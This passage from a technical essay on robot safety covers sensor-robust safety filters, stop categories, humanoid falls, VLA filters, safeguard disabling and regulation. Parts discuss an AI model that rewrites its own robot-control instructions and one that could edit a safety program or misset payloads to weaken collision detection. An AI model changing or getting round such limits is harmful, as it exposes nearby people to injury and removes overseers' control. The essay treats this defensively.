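In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) ran the first experiment with such a filter on a physical machine, a modified Segway that balances itself on two wheels. They required the Segway to stay within 2 m of its starting position. A camera on the vehicle estimated its position, and a motion-capture system measured its true position. They used these measurements to set the error bound at 0.4 m.

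The Segway then drove forward at 1 m/s. With an ordinary filter, the estimated position stayed inside the limit, but the true position crossed it after 6.7 seconds. With the measurement-robust filter, both positions stayed inside. The experiment shows clearly that a filter can meet its condition at the estimated position while the vehicle breaks the limit. It is weaker evidence about reliability, since Cosner and colleagues report one run of each kind and derived the error bound from the equipment they then tested. The robust filter would also stop the Segway at least 40 cm too early if the camera were exactly right.

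### The successors of 2025 and 2026

Later researchers addressed several weaknesses of this filter, beginning with its need for an error bound. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) lets the designer choose a safety margin without first knowing how large the errors are. The robot stays in the original safe set if the errors are small, and in an enlarged version of that set if they are larger. The designer needs an error bound only to calculate the size of the enlarged set.

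In the force example, the new condition works like a fixed guard band. If the margin is equivalent to 10 N, the arm stops advancing at a reading of 130 N. If that reading is 15 N too low, the true force is 145 N, which is within the enlarged safe set but still puts 5 N more than the limit on a person's hand. The advantage is that the excess is predictable and grows gradually with the error.

Nanayakkara and colleagues tested the idea only in simulation. One robot had to stay in a corridor while its state estimate made it seem farther from the walls than it was. An ordinary filter let the robot leave the corridor even when the errors were small. A large margin kept it inside, but when the actual errors were small, the robot stayed near the middle and did not follow its assigned path.

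A filter may also calculate that the robot must brake harder than its motors allow, which leaves no permitted action. Van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, solve this with a backup manoeuvre, much as SARA shield adds a braking manoeuvre to each movement. The filter predicts where the manoeuvre would take the estimated state and surrounds that path with a tube wide enough to contain the true path. A safe action exists as long as the whole tube stays in the safe set and ends somewhere the robot can remain. In one simulation the tube narrowed as measurements accumulated, so the filter became less cautious. The proof assumes known bounds on the noise and the initial error.

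Requiring an action to be safe in every state the robot might be in can also leave it unable to decide. If an obstacle lies almost straight ahead, the robot may not know whether the obstacle is slightly to its left or right. Steering left is unsafe in one case and steering right in the other, so the robot may slow down and wait. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) relaxes the requirement with two filters. The first assumes the worst case for how the robot would move without steering, but judges the effect of steering from the estimated state alone. The second is a neural network trained to imitate the first and then adjusted to be less cautious.

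They compared these with earlier filters on a simulated drone that had to fly around an obstacle, with 1,000 flights for each filter at each level of error. "Unsafe" flights broke a safety limit, and "unfinished" ones stayed safe but ran out of time:

| Filter | Unsafe, small error | Unsafe, larger error | Unfinished, small / larger error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary barrier function | 0.1% | 17.7% | 0% / 0% |
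| Fixed margin, small | 0% | 15.5% | 0% / 0% |
| Fixed margin, large | 0% | 3.8% | 0% / 0% |
| Safe for every possible state | 0% | 0% | 3.0% / 2.0% |
| Rober's first filter | 0% | 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Rober's learned filter | 0% | 0% | 0% / 0% |

The fixed-margin filters are the kind Nanayakkara and colleagues introduced. Their results show how hard it is to choose a margin without knowing how large the errors are. The filter that considers every possible state had no unsafe flights, but each calculation took 45 ms, compared with 0.57 ms for the learned filter.

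Rober and colleagues also tested the learned filter on a real four-legged robot, a Unitree Go2, that had to pass two obstacles. The robot estimated its position from its own movements and underestimated the distance it had travelled by up to 18%. The researchers also added a sideways bias of 15 cm. The robot was safe in 7 of 10 trials with an ordinary filter and in all 10 with the learned filter. If the two filters were equally safe, all three collisions would happen with the ordinary filter about one time in ten by chance, so the result suggests that the learned filter is safer but doesn't establish it.

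### When the error bound is wrong

In the Go2 trials, Rober and colleagues set the error bound to cover the drift and bias they had added. Engineers don't know in advance exactly what errors a working robot's sensors will have. In the force example, suppose they assume an error of at most 10 N, but the sensor has warmed up since calibration and reads 15 N low. The filter lets the arm advance until the reading is 130 N, when the true force is 145 N. At every step, the filter calculates that the action is safe in all the states it considers, but those states don't include the true one, and nothing triggers an alarm.

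Nanayakkara and colleagues point out that the original measurement-robust method does not inherently guarantee safety in this situation. They also simulated a system that started slightly outside its safe set. When the error was large enough, the state grew without limit under the original method but stayed bounded under theirs.

Noise that follows a bell curve has no maximum, so any finite error bound leaves some chance of a larger error. If engineers choose a bound that covers 99.9% of readings, as in the threshold example, the bound is 25.5 N and the arm stops advancing at a reading of 114.5 N, the same as the threshold. The filter slows the arm instead of tripping, so it avoids sudden false stops, but the arm still cannot push with 120 N.

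### Redundant sensors, self-checks and learned bounds

Engineers can install more sensors and compare their readings, as a two-channel force trip compares its two results. This can expose a broken sensor, but it is much less effective at detecting moderate bias. If each sensor may be off by 10 N in either direction, two healthy sensors can differ by 20 N before noise. With noise of 5 N in each, engineers would have to tolerate a difference of about 43 N to keep false alarms to one in a thousand comparisons, so a sensor that reads 30 N low would usually pass. Averaging 25 readings from each sensor would reduce the tolerance to about 25 N but would delay the comparison.

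Stopping the arm when either sensor passes the threshold, as the two-channel rule also does, causes more false stops. With the threshold at 114.5 N and two unbiased sensors, the arm would stop on about 33% of readings during the 110 N push, compared with 18% with one sensor.

Sensors of the same type are likely to share errors, too. *Compact Optical Single-axis Joint Torque Sensor Using Redundant Photo-Reflectors and Quadratic-Programming Calibration* (2026) describes a sensor with more optical elements than it needs. The elements still shared an error, because the readings drifted with heat from the sensor's own electronics and would also drift with heat from a motor. The designers had to measure this drift in a temperature chamber and correct for it. After the correction, the RMS error in their one-hour tests was at most 0.044 newton-metres, or about 0.1 N with a lever arm of half a metre.

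Sensors of different types share fewer errors. For example, a wrist sensor and joint sensors both depend on the tool weight someone typed in, but a pressure pad on the arm's surface does not.

The robot could also check its own sensors. The simplest check resets a sensor's zero point when nothing is touching the hand, as the software in *ForceHarness* does. This corrects a constant offset but tests the sensor only when it is unloaded. The gripper that squeezed with 4.06 N instead of 5 N while loosening could pass this check, because its error appeared under load.

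*Automated Continuous Force-Torque Sensor Bias Estimation* (2024) describes a check that runs while the arm moves. Software predicts the force that the gripper's weight and motion should produce at the wrist and compares it with the sensor reading. It treats a lasting difference as sensor bias and tracks how that bias drifts. This requires the gripper's mass and balance to be "known with certainty". If the robot picks up a half-kilogram bottle without updating those values, the software could treat the bottle's 5 N weight as bias. It could also treat the force of a person leaning steadily on the gripper as bias, and would then subtract the force that the limit is supposed to control.

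The robot could also learn how large its errors are. Dean and colleagues propose using the barrier condition to decide where engineers should collect data, so that the errors are small enough wherever the robot has to act. Learned corrections can work very well, as the heat experiment showed, but their accuracy depends on the data. Kim and colleagues trained their network on temperatures from −20 to 60 °C, so the results give little reason to trust it at 80 °C. Rober and colleagues state that their learned filter has no formal guarantee away from its training data. Conformal prediction also depends on the data, because its guaranteed probability holds only when new errors resemble the old ones.

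Learned predictions of force can also be much too low in the worst case. In *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020), researchers measured collisions of a KUKA arm at a grid of positions and speeds, and fitted a formula to predict the force in between. When they repeated the same collision three times, the forces had a standard deviation of at most 3.09 N, but the formula underestimated the force by as much as 22 N. Engineers who based their guard band only on the variation between repeated collisions would have made it far too small.

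These methods work best together because each handles errors that the others miss. A different type of sensor can reveal a wrong tool weight, a zero check can remove an offset, and a learned correction can reduce drift caused by heat. Engineers still have to decide how much remaining error to allow for, and they can base that decision only on conditions they have tested or can justify.

### The finger that the tools did not report

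All these methods try to make measurements more accurate or to allow for their error. But a robot can also break a limit when every measurement is correct, if none of them covers the part that causes the danger. Yang and Xu found a clear case in November (*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, 2026).

In one experiment, a language model used nine software tools to control a simulated arm that moved objects around on a table. One of the tools reported the position of the gripper's tip. A second language model studied the failures and rewrote the first model's instructions, which consisted of general rules and measured facts. Every number in a fact had to come from a tool result. The system kept a rewrite only if the robot then completed at least three more validation episodes than before, without an increase in unsafe ones. An episode was unsafe if any part of the arm or gripper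 touched the table.

The robot improved a great deal. On types of task that it had not practised, the original instructions led to success in 42 of 99 episodes, and the rewritten ones in 60 to 84. But seven episodes in the tests on unpractised tasks were unsafe, and all of them happened under rewritten instructions. (Each episode allowed the model only 14 requests. The original version used them all up more often, so it had fewer chances to touch the table.)

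Yang and Xu replayed the seven episodes and found that the rear of the right finger had touched the table first each time. When the gripper points straight down, this part is 12 mm lower than the tip. In six episodes, the model had moved the tip to a height of 12 mm, which left the rear of the finger a fraction of a millimetre above the table. The gripper's small movement as it closed then caused contact. In the seventh, the gripper had tilted by 8.5 degrees, and the rear of the finger touched the table while the tip was still 20 mm above it.

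More accurate or redundant measurements of the tip would not have helped, because the limit was on the wrong point. The tip really was at least 10 mm above the table in all seven positions, so a measurement-robust filter enforcing that height would have allowed them all.

The robot could not learn this either. The second model received a report that an episode had been unsafe, and it could have written a rule requiring more clearance. But no tool result showed how much clearance the finger needed, and the system rejected any number that was not based on a measurement. This restriction kept guesses out of the instructions, but it also excluded the 12 mm clearance that would have prevented most of the contacts.

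Yang and Xu conclude that this limit belongs in the software that moves the arm, where the language model cannot change it. That software should account for the shape and tilt of the whole gripper and reject any command that would bring part of it too close to the table. They did not test this, because changing the simulator partway through would have made their results impossible to compare.

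## Whether stopping is safe

When a check refuses a command or a protective device trips, the robot usually stops. This protects people only if the stopped robot is in a safe state, meaning it can be left that way without danger. A fenced arm that welds car doors is in a safe state as soon as it stands still with its motors off. A robot that is holding something, balancing or touching a person may still be dangerous at that point.

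The three stop categories differ in how long they rely on the controller. A category 0 stop cuts motor power at once, so it works even when the controller is faulty. A category 1 stop brakes the robot before cutting power, so it depends on the controller until the robot has halted. A category 2 stop keeps the power on, so it depends on the controller for as long as the robot is stopped.

### Clamped hands and held loads

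Suppose an arm is pressing someone's hand against a table with 140 N when the force limit trips. In a category 0 stop, the brakes lock the joints. This stops the force from rising but doesn't remove it, because the hand is still squeezed between the arm and the table. If the arm sags before its brakes or bolts catch, as the Franka Research 3 does, the force may increase.

If the hand has the stiffness that ISO/TS 15066 assumes, 75 N per millimetre, a force of 140 N compresses it by about 1.9 mm, so the robot would only need to retreat 2 mm to free it. The motors need power to do that, so a category 2 stop followed by a short retreat is the better choice here. The retreat is also risky, because another person's arm may be behind the robot's elbow.

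Stopping also prolongs contact, so if a robot arm stops with a hot metal surface against a trapped hand, a touch that would have been harmless can cause a burn.

If a robot's gripper needs power to stay closed, a category 0 stop makes it drop a heavy load. A 20 kg crate that falls one metre lands with about 196 joules. That is 400 times the limit that SARA shield, the filter that verifies a stop before each movement, sets for a blunt blow to the hand. Designers can prevent the drop with a gripper that a spring holds closed and a motor opens. But after a power cut, the spring will also keep hold of a trapped finger, even though the gripper should then open.

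A category 1 stop works well for a heavy load or a pan of hot oil if the robot sets it down during the controlled part of the stop. A robot that freezes with the pan in the air hasn't spilled anything, but the oil will stay hot for a long time and someone will have to take the pan from it.

### Robots that fall over

A balancing robot is the clearest exception to the rule that a stopped robot is safe. Agility Robotics, the American maker of the two-legged warehouse robot Digit, reports in *Built for the Real World* that it added an external safety controller to an early Digit that had previously had only a remote emergency stop. The controller created a new risk, because the robot fell over when communication between the two failed. False stops from sensor errors would be just as dangerous in a robot that falls whenever it stops.

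Agility later added an onboard safety computer and a category 1 stop. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, when someone presses the emergency stop, the motors keep their power until Digit can stop without falling. A category 2 stop is less suitable near people because a humanoid has to keep balancing even when standing still and may have to take a step.

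The newest model, Digit 5, is 1.81 m tall and weighs 129 kg, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026). If its joints locked in mid-step and it toppled like a rigid, uniform pole of length L, its top would hit the floor at

v = √(3gL) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.81) ≈ 7.3 m/s

and the fall would release about 1,150 joules. (With limp joints it would crumple instead, probably with a softer landing.) Limits on walking speed do nothing about this. China's first six national standards for humanoid robots take effect in April 2027 and suggest a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people, as the Beijing newspaper 北京日报's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026) explains. At that speed, a 129 kg robot has a kinetic energy of 16 joules, about a seventieth of the energy of the fall.

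ISO 25785-1, the international standard for such machines, is unfinished. It will cover industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability". ISO defines these as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. In June 2026 the standard was a committee draft, and the committee writing it was starting an internal consultation. National standards bodies normally vote on a later draft before ISO publishes a standard.

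The standard's scope is narrow. It applies only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it leaves out robots whose speed and direction an operator controls entirely. It doesn't cover the hazards of loads such as molten metal or acid. It covers only the robot, and a second part will cover how installers use the robot. Agility proposed the standard, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, and helps to write it, so the company has experience of the problem and a commercial interest in the solution.

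*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that interest is growing in control methods that cope with falls and hardware failures, but that work to adapt the main safety standards lags behind.

### The humanoid that kneels

Agility's earlier robots worked behind physical barriers. The company said the onboard safety computer and the category 1 stop were "still not enough" to guarantee the safety of people nearby. It designed Digit 5, which it launched in September 2026, for what it calls cooperative safety, which means sharing a space with people at a safe distance, without barriers.

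The humanoid robot Digit 5 continuously monitors for people and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position", according to the company's announcement, quoted in *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (Pearl, 2026). Pras Velagapudi, the company's chief technology officer, said that the response depends on what sort of human presence the robot detects. In a promotional video described in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026), the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

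Kneeling brings the robot's weight close to the floor, so it would fall a much shorter distance. If it can also hold that posture without power, it can safely turn off its motors. In an interview for McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility's chief executive described a similar sequence, in which the robot must first recognise that it has met a person and "not a stone pillar", and then power off parts of itself.

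The safe state therefore depends on a camera system and an AI model detecting people early enough. Suppose, for illustration, that detecting a person and kneeling take two seconds in total. A person walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 m in that time. The robot is 1.81 m tall and could fall on anyone within that distance, so to finish kneeling in time it must start detecting the person when they are about 5 m away. A person who steps out from behind a shelf may already be closer than that, so the robot would also have to slow down or stay low near blind corners.

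The video is good evidence that Digit 5 can kneel when someone appears, but one scene can't show how often it would fail to. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) notes that legged humanoids are still less predictable near people than similar wheeled robots, and a bigger safety risk.

### Work left half done

A robot that stops safely can still leave its task in a dangerous state. A robot that halts while cooking leaves the stove on. One that halts after adding the first of two chemicals may leave a mixture that heats up until the second is added. None of the three stop categories solves this, because they describe only the robot's motors. The closest fit is a category 1 stop in which the robot first brings the process to a point where it can safely be left.

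Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, makes this point about industrial robots whose permission to act is withdrawn partway through a task. Physical actions are not "atomic" because they can be left partly done, unlike a bank transfer, which happens completely or not at all. Engineers should therefore approve an exit for each stage of a task.

Some ways to stop safely may already exist. ISA-88, a standard for batch processes such as chemical production, and PackML, a scheme for packaging machines, both define states for pausing and aborting, and many valves have a set position for when power fails. Gill-Lakhowal advises engineers to verify that these cover every stage, and to test the system by withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing what happens with the approved plan. This is manageable for a packing machine with a dozen stages, but a household robot that makes up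 its own tasks has no fixed list of stages to approve.

### When two limits leave no permitted action

Suppose a gripper is holding a glass jug under two limits. It must never squeeze harder than 30 N, because the glass might break, and it must never let the jug slip. With two fingers and a friction coefficient of 0.3, the squeeze it needs is

squeeze = weight ÷ (2 × 0.3)

An empty 1 kg jug weighs 9.8 N and needs a squeeze of about 16 N, so the robot can easily satisfy both limits. If someone pours in a litre of water, the jug needs 33 N, and no squeeze satisfies both limits. Stopping the arm doesn't help, because a motionless jug needs the same grip as a moving one.

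A single limit can also be impossible to satisfy. The check in *CT-SAFR* requires a robot to stay more than 1.5 m from every active worker. If two workers in a narrow aisle approach the robot from opposite sides until they are 2.8 m apart, every spot between them is too close to at least one of them.

A safety filter looks for the permitted action closest to the one the AI proposed, and in these situations there is none to find. One option is to relax a limit. The designer keeps the first limit strict and adds an allowance, s, to the barrier condition for the second:

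choose u and s to minimise ½‖u − u_AI‖² + p × s², subject to: rate of change of h₂ ≥ −α × h₂ − s

Here h₂ is the margin left under the second limit, and p is the penalty for using the allowance s. A large p keeps s small, but no value of p makes it zero when the limits conflict. If the designer relaxes the squeeze limit, the gripper presses with about 33 N and the glass probably survives.

The other option is to stop. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a filter that makes an emergency stop when it finds no safe action. The filter uses a VLA's internal activity to identify the object the robot is going to touch, and treats everything else as an obstacle. If the signal is unclear, it treats every object as an obstacle, including the one the robot is supposed to pick up.

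They tested the filter on four sets of simulated tasks in which an obstacle moved into the robot's way. On average, the robot hit something in 76% of runs without the filter and 27% with it, and completed about 69% of tasks either way. The filter accounts only for the robot's hand, so the rest of the arm could still cause collisions. Stopping also has a limited effect on collisions with moving obstacles, because they can still hit a stopped arm.

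Two limits that can conflict cannot both be absolute. Once the jug is full, the robot will break one of its limits whatever it does, even if it does nothing. Ranking the limits, as AutoRT's constitution ranks its foundational rules, determines which one the robot breaks, but the lower-ranked limit then applies only when it does not conflict with the higher one.

Designers can still keep both limits by keeping the robot out of situations where they conflict. The robot can obey both limits while holding a jug of up to about 1.8 kg, so it could refuse to lift any jug that might weigh more when full, or hold jugs only slightly above a table. That works as long as the designers have foreseen the conflict and nobody hands the robot a fuller jug than expected.

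### How a filter's corrections disturb a VLA

A filter can also leave the robot in a position that is safe but unfamiliar. A VLA learns from recordings of people steering a robot through a task, and it performs reliably only in situations like those in the recordings. When a filter pushes the arm around an obstacle, the arm may end up in a position that appears in none of the recordings.

In November 2026, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, measured the effect on a real Franka arm. They used two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, and two tasks, putting a sponge into a basket and closing a drawer. An obstacle always blocked the direct path. Each VLA learned from 200 recordings, and the researchers varied 150 of them. The ordinary set repeated the direct path. A second set took curved and sideways paths with no obstacle in the way, and a third went over or around an obstacle.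 The table shows how many of 20 runs completed the task without a collision:

| Training and filter | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, no filter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary, with filter | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Varied paths, with filter | 13 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Around obstacles, with filter | 15 | 18 | 15 | 18 |

Without the filter, the robot collided in every run. With it, none of the 240 runs in the table had a collision, but π0.5 with ordinary training almost stopped completing its tasks. Counting runs with collisions, its completions fell from 6 to 1 out of 20 on the sponge task and from 9 to 1 out of 20 on the drawer task. The filter affected GR00T less, with drawer completions falling from 14 to 8 and sponge completions rising from 7 to 8.

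The remedy works by making the training situations more like those the filter causes. Huang and colleagues prove that if the new recordings are closer to those situations than the ordinary recordings are, any mixture of the two is also closer than the ordinary recordings alone. This condition is hard to meet because nobody knows in advance exactly where a filter will push the robot. The varied paths seem to have met it even though those recordings contained no obstacles. The skill also carried over between tasks. When π0.5's training was split evenly between sponge recordings with obstacles and ordinary drawer recordings, its safe completions of the drawer task rose from 5% to 65%.

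The filter was still necessary after better training. When the researchers switched it off for the sponge task, π0.5 avoided collisions in 80% of runs after training on varied paths and in 65% after training on obstacles. With unfamiliar obstacles, those rates fell to 50% and 35%.

Another way to avoid the disturbance is to let the filter slow or stop the robot on its intended path but never steer it off. The VLA then stays in familiar situations. However, the robot can't go around obstacles, so in these tests it would have waited in front of the obstacle until the run ended. Waiting would be harmless if the robot were carrying a sponge, but a robot carrying a hot pan would still need somewhere to put it.

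### What a designed fallback requires

Engineers can reply that these failures come from badly chosen stops, and that designing a fallback solves most of them. The arm can back off by 2 mm, the humanoid can kneel, and the cooking robot can turn off the stove before it stops. This is largely right, and Agility's experience supports it, since the company went from a robot that fell to one that kneels.

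A fallback has to be available from every state the robot enters, so the robot has to check for one before each movement. SARA shield makes this check for braking. A humanoid carrying a crate would likewise take a step only if it could still kneel afterward with the crate in its hands. The check also has to cover all the limits at once, since a kneel that prevents a fall may bring the crate down on someone's foot. The battery also has to last, and the sensors and controller have to keep working, until the fallback is complete.

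The case for separate safety hardware is weaker when a safe stop depends on a working controller. Cutting power to a robot arm is reliable because it depends on almost nothing else working, whereas a legged robot can kneel only if its balance software and most of its leg motors work and the floor is suitable. Digit's safety computer is built to performance level d, but if the balance software is faulty, the computer can only leave it running or cut the power and let the robot fall.

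Small failure rates therefore matter more than they would for an arm. Suppose a warehouse has 150 humanoids, each kneels 20 times a day, and one kneel in 10,000 fails. One of them would then fall about every three days. Most of those falls would hurt nobody if the robots began to kneel while people were still several metres away, so the distance at which a robot reliably detects a person may matter as much as how well it kneels.

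## Whether the limit can be changed or switched off

Anyone who can edit a robot's settings can change a limit stored there as a number. The manufacturer chooses the factory values and can change them later through a software update. The installer adjusts them to suit the workplace, and a user with the password can adjust them again. An intruder who breaks into the robot's computer or network may be able to change the settings or interfere with the software that enforces them. An AI model that writes the robot's control code can change anything that code is able to modify.

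### A collision threshold behind a PIN

The manual for the RO1, a robot arm from the American company Standard Bots, describes an easy way to change its collision limits. According to Standard Bots' *Safety*, the arm detects collisions from the current in its joint motors, which indicates torque, and from an accelerometer in each joint, with a separate threshold for each method. To change a threshold, a person opens the safety settings, taps "Unlock", re-enters the robot's PIN and applies the new value. The manual describes no other barrier. The word "re-enter" suggests that operators already use the same PIN to run the robot, in which case they can all change its safety settings.

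Suppose the torque threshold is 20 newton-metres. With a lever arm of half a metre, the robot stops when it meets a force of 40 N. If an operator who is tired of interruptions raises the threshold to 80 newton-metres, the robot stops only at 160 N, above the 140 N limit for a clamped hand. The robot would look the same to a colleague who starts work the next morning.

The RO1's speed controls are more conservative. They include a global limit, a slider and a limit for each step of a program, and the lowest one always applies. A program can therefore slow the arm down but cannot make it exceed the global limit. An AI model that wrote the program would be bound by the same limit if it had no access to the safety settings.

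Collision detection can be weakened without changing its threshold, because it depends on how much weight the arm is carrying, and the program supplies that figure. Standard Bots lets a program set the payload in a separate step or as part of a gripper command. A program that sets the payload too low could hide part of a downward push, as the wrong tool weight did earlier. An AI model could make this mistake by misjudging the weight of a bottle.

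In *ForceHarness*, the 25 N stop ran in a separate program that GPT-6 Astra could not change. An AI model that writes and installs the arm's control code might be able to edit such a program too, unless the program runs on a computer the model cannot alter and the password is stored where the model cannot read it.

### How often people disable safeguards

The best evidence on what people do with safety devices comes from older kinds of machine. For DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, the German accident insurers surveyed 839 people between 2020 and 2022, most of them workplace safety professionals. On average, respondents estimated that people had disabled safeguards on 27.2% of the machines in their companies, temporarily for a particular task on 17.2% and permanently on 10%. Permanent disabling is more dangerous because some of the people nearby don't know about it.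 In wood and metal processing, the estimated total was 39.6%.

These are estimates, and they varied widely. The insurers also recruited respondents through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media, so people with a special interest in the subject may have been more likely to answer.

In an earlier German study, *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006), Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 experts and analysed about 200 machines in detail. Its best-known figure is 37%, but accounts differ on what that measures. DGUV gives it as the share of stationary industrial machines affected by bypassing, while *Machine safety* (2012), an article in the safety standards newsletter KANBrief, gives it as the share of protective devices bypassed. This makes it unclear how far the problem has shrunk since 2006, although 57.3% of respondents to the later survey believed that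 it had become less common over the previous ten years.

People mostly disable safeguards to get a job done. In the later survey, 63.3% of respondents named finding and clearing faults among the tasks that most often lead to it, 52.1% named setting up and adjusting the machine, and 51.1% named repairs. In all three, a worker may need to watch the machine move from close by, and many machines have no safe mode for that. Hofmann (2022), in *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, writes that workers experience a badly designed protective device as harassment. *Why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks*, a report on a British study by the Health and Safety Laboratory, also identifies poor machine design as a major factor and notes that workers often found the guards impractical.

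Managers often know. About half of the people in the DGUV survey (50.7%) could recall a case in which a superior was aware of a disabled safeguard, and 21.3% had seen a manufacturer's own staff disable one. Companies that tolerated the practice also had more accidents:

| | Managers tolerate it | Managers do not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines with a disabled safeguard | 33% | 22.9% |
| Machines with a permanently disabled safeguard | 10.9% | 5.7% |
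| Accident rate from disabled safeguards | 36.8% | 17.9% |

The managers' attitude may not explain the whole difference, because a company with awkward machines might have more tolerant managers and more accidents. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item from a French organisation that follows workplace risks, cites a figure of about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany from tampering with protective devices.

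A robot's force trip is a protective device, like a light barrier, rather than a movable guard, like a hinged cover in front of a saw. In the German survey, 45.4% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently disabled movable guards, but only 14.9% said so of protective devices. DGUV explains that protective devices get in the way less. People might therefore usually leave a force trip alone, but one that needlessly stops the robot several times an hour gets in the way a great deal. The survey had no question about false stops, so it doesn't show how many of them people will tolerate.

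### When a cautious threshold makes a robot less safe

In the earlier example of a force sensor with noise but no bias and a hard limit of 140 N, a threshold of 114.5 N missed almost no pushes of 140 N, while a threshold of 130 N missed about 2%. Judged by missed pushes alone, the lower threshold is much safer. However, it often stopped a permitted push of 110 N, whereas the 130 N threshold caused hardly any false stops.

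Now let d be the share of robots on which someone has switched the check off, and m the share of dangerous pushes that a working check misses. Across all the robots, the share missed is

d + (1 − d) × m

Suppose that frequent false stops lead people to switch off the check on 10% of the robots with the cautious threshold, but on only 1% of the others. These shares are invented, though 10% is also the survey's figure for machines with permanently disabled safeguards. The results are

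- threshold of 114.5 N: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0 = 10% missed
- threshold of 130 N: 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02 ≈ 3% missed

The cautious threshold is safer only if people switch it off on fewer than about 3% of robots. It compares even less well for harder pushes. A working check set at 130 N almost never misses a push of 150 N, so nearly all the misses come from robots whose check is switched off, which are 10% of the robots with the cautious threshold and 1% of the others.

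An operator may raise the threshold instead of switching the check off. The operator will probably judge the new value by how rarely the robot stops, because missed contacts are usually harder to notice than false stops.

False stops don't justify high thresholds in general, because an installer can look for the cause before the operators lose patience. The RO1 logs the time and measured force of every collision it detects. If the robot keeps stopping at the same step with nobody near, the installer can correct the payload or change the task without changing the threshold.

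### Rules on changing safety settings

The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 was the first to include security requirements. ANSI says they cover cybersecurity "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety", which would include tampering with a force threshold but presumably not the theft of production data. The standard also requires a mode selector that locks in each position, such as a key switch, or an equivalent such as access codes. One mode is manual control at reduced speed. When well designed, this mode removes a common motive for disabling a safeguard, because it lets people set up the robot and look for faults with its protection still working.

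The European Union goes further in *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. Its Annex III requires the manufacturer to establish the limits of the safety functions in a risk assessment. After that, "no modifications are allowed to the settings or rules" by the machine or its operators if they could lead to a hazardous situation. The ban explicitly includes the machine's learning phase, so a robot may learn new movements on the job as long as it doesn't change its force limit to a dangerous level.

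The Regulation's definition of an operator includes anyone who installs, adjusts, maintains, cleans or repairs the machine. The manufacturer must design the control system so that operators cannot change the limit to an unsafe value. It can still offer adjustable thresholds if every available setting is safe. A PIN that unlocks the full range seems harder to defend, because the people it is meant to restrict may know it.

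Annex III also requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. The machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not. It must also keep a log of interventions and new safety software versions for five years after each upload, which makes a dangerous change harder to deny but doesn't prevent it.

The Regulation does not cover machines specially designed for temporary research use in laboratories, and machines lawfully put on the market before it starts to apply in January 2027 may stay on the market. A European Union amendment of July 2026 keeps that starting date but instructs the Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI systems to Annex III, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the Regulation will then be the main set of technical rules for AI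 that performs a safety function in a machine.

Written rules have had a limited effect so far. Manufacturers and employers in Germany already had a duty to remove incentives for disabling safeguards when the accident insurers carried out their later survey.

### The Figure AI lawsuit

A manufacturer can also weaken a robot's protection before anyone buys it. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the Californian humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. Gruendel accuses Figure of weakening a robot's protection before sale and alleges that it fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives.

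Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* summarises the complaint, which alleges that the Figure 02 robot produced forces in impact tests that were more than 20 times the human pain threshold and more than enough to fracture an adult's skull. The complaint also alleges that Figure removed or downgraded safety features, including an emergency stop's certification, and dropped a physical safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked. Ngo (2025), in *Engineer says he was fired after warning Figure AI’s robot could*, reports a further claim that Figure "gutted" a product safety plan after the plan helped the company win investment.

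A Figure spokesperson said the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, and called the allegations falsehoods that it would discredit in court. Figure had not filed a response when the first reports appeared. No ruling or settlement seems to have become public since, so the allegations remain unproven.

The figure of 20 times is hard to interpret, because pain thresholds differ several-fold between parts of the body and Kalil doesn't specify which one the tests used. An impact test may also show what a robot's motors can do with no limit active, rather than what the robot would do in someone's home. The alleged removal of safety features matters more here. A PIN or an access code protects a limit from users and intruders, but the company that builds the robot can leave the limit out. Only outsiders such as a regulator, an independent test laboratory or a court can do much about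 that.

### Correcting a limit that was wrong

A limit may be set at the wrong number and need correcting, although it would be simplest to make limits impossible to change. ISO/TS 15066 gave a provisional limit of 110 N for a clamped abdomen, but the later Fraunhofer tests put it at about 60 N. A manufacturer that had already sold 10,000 robots with the higher value would then need to lower it.

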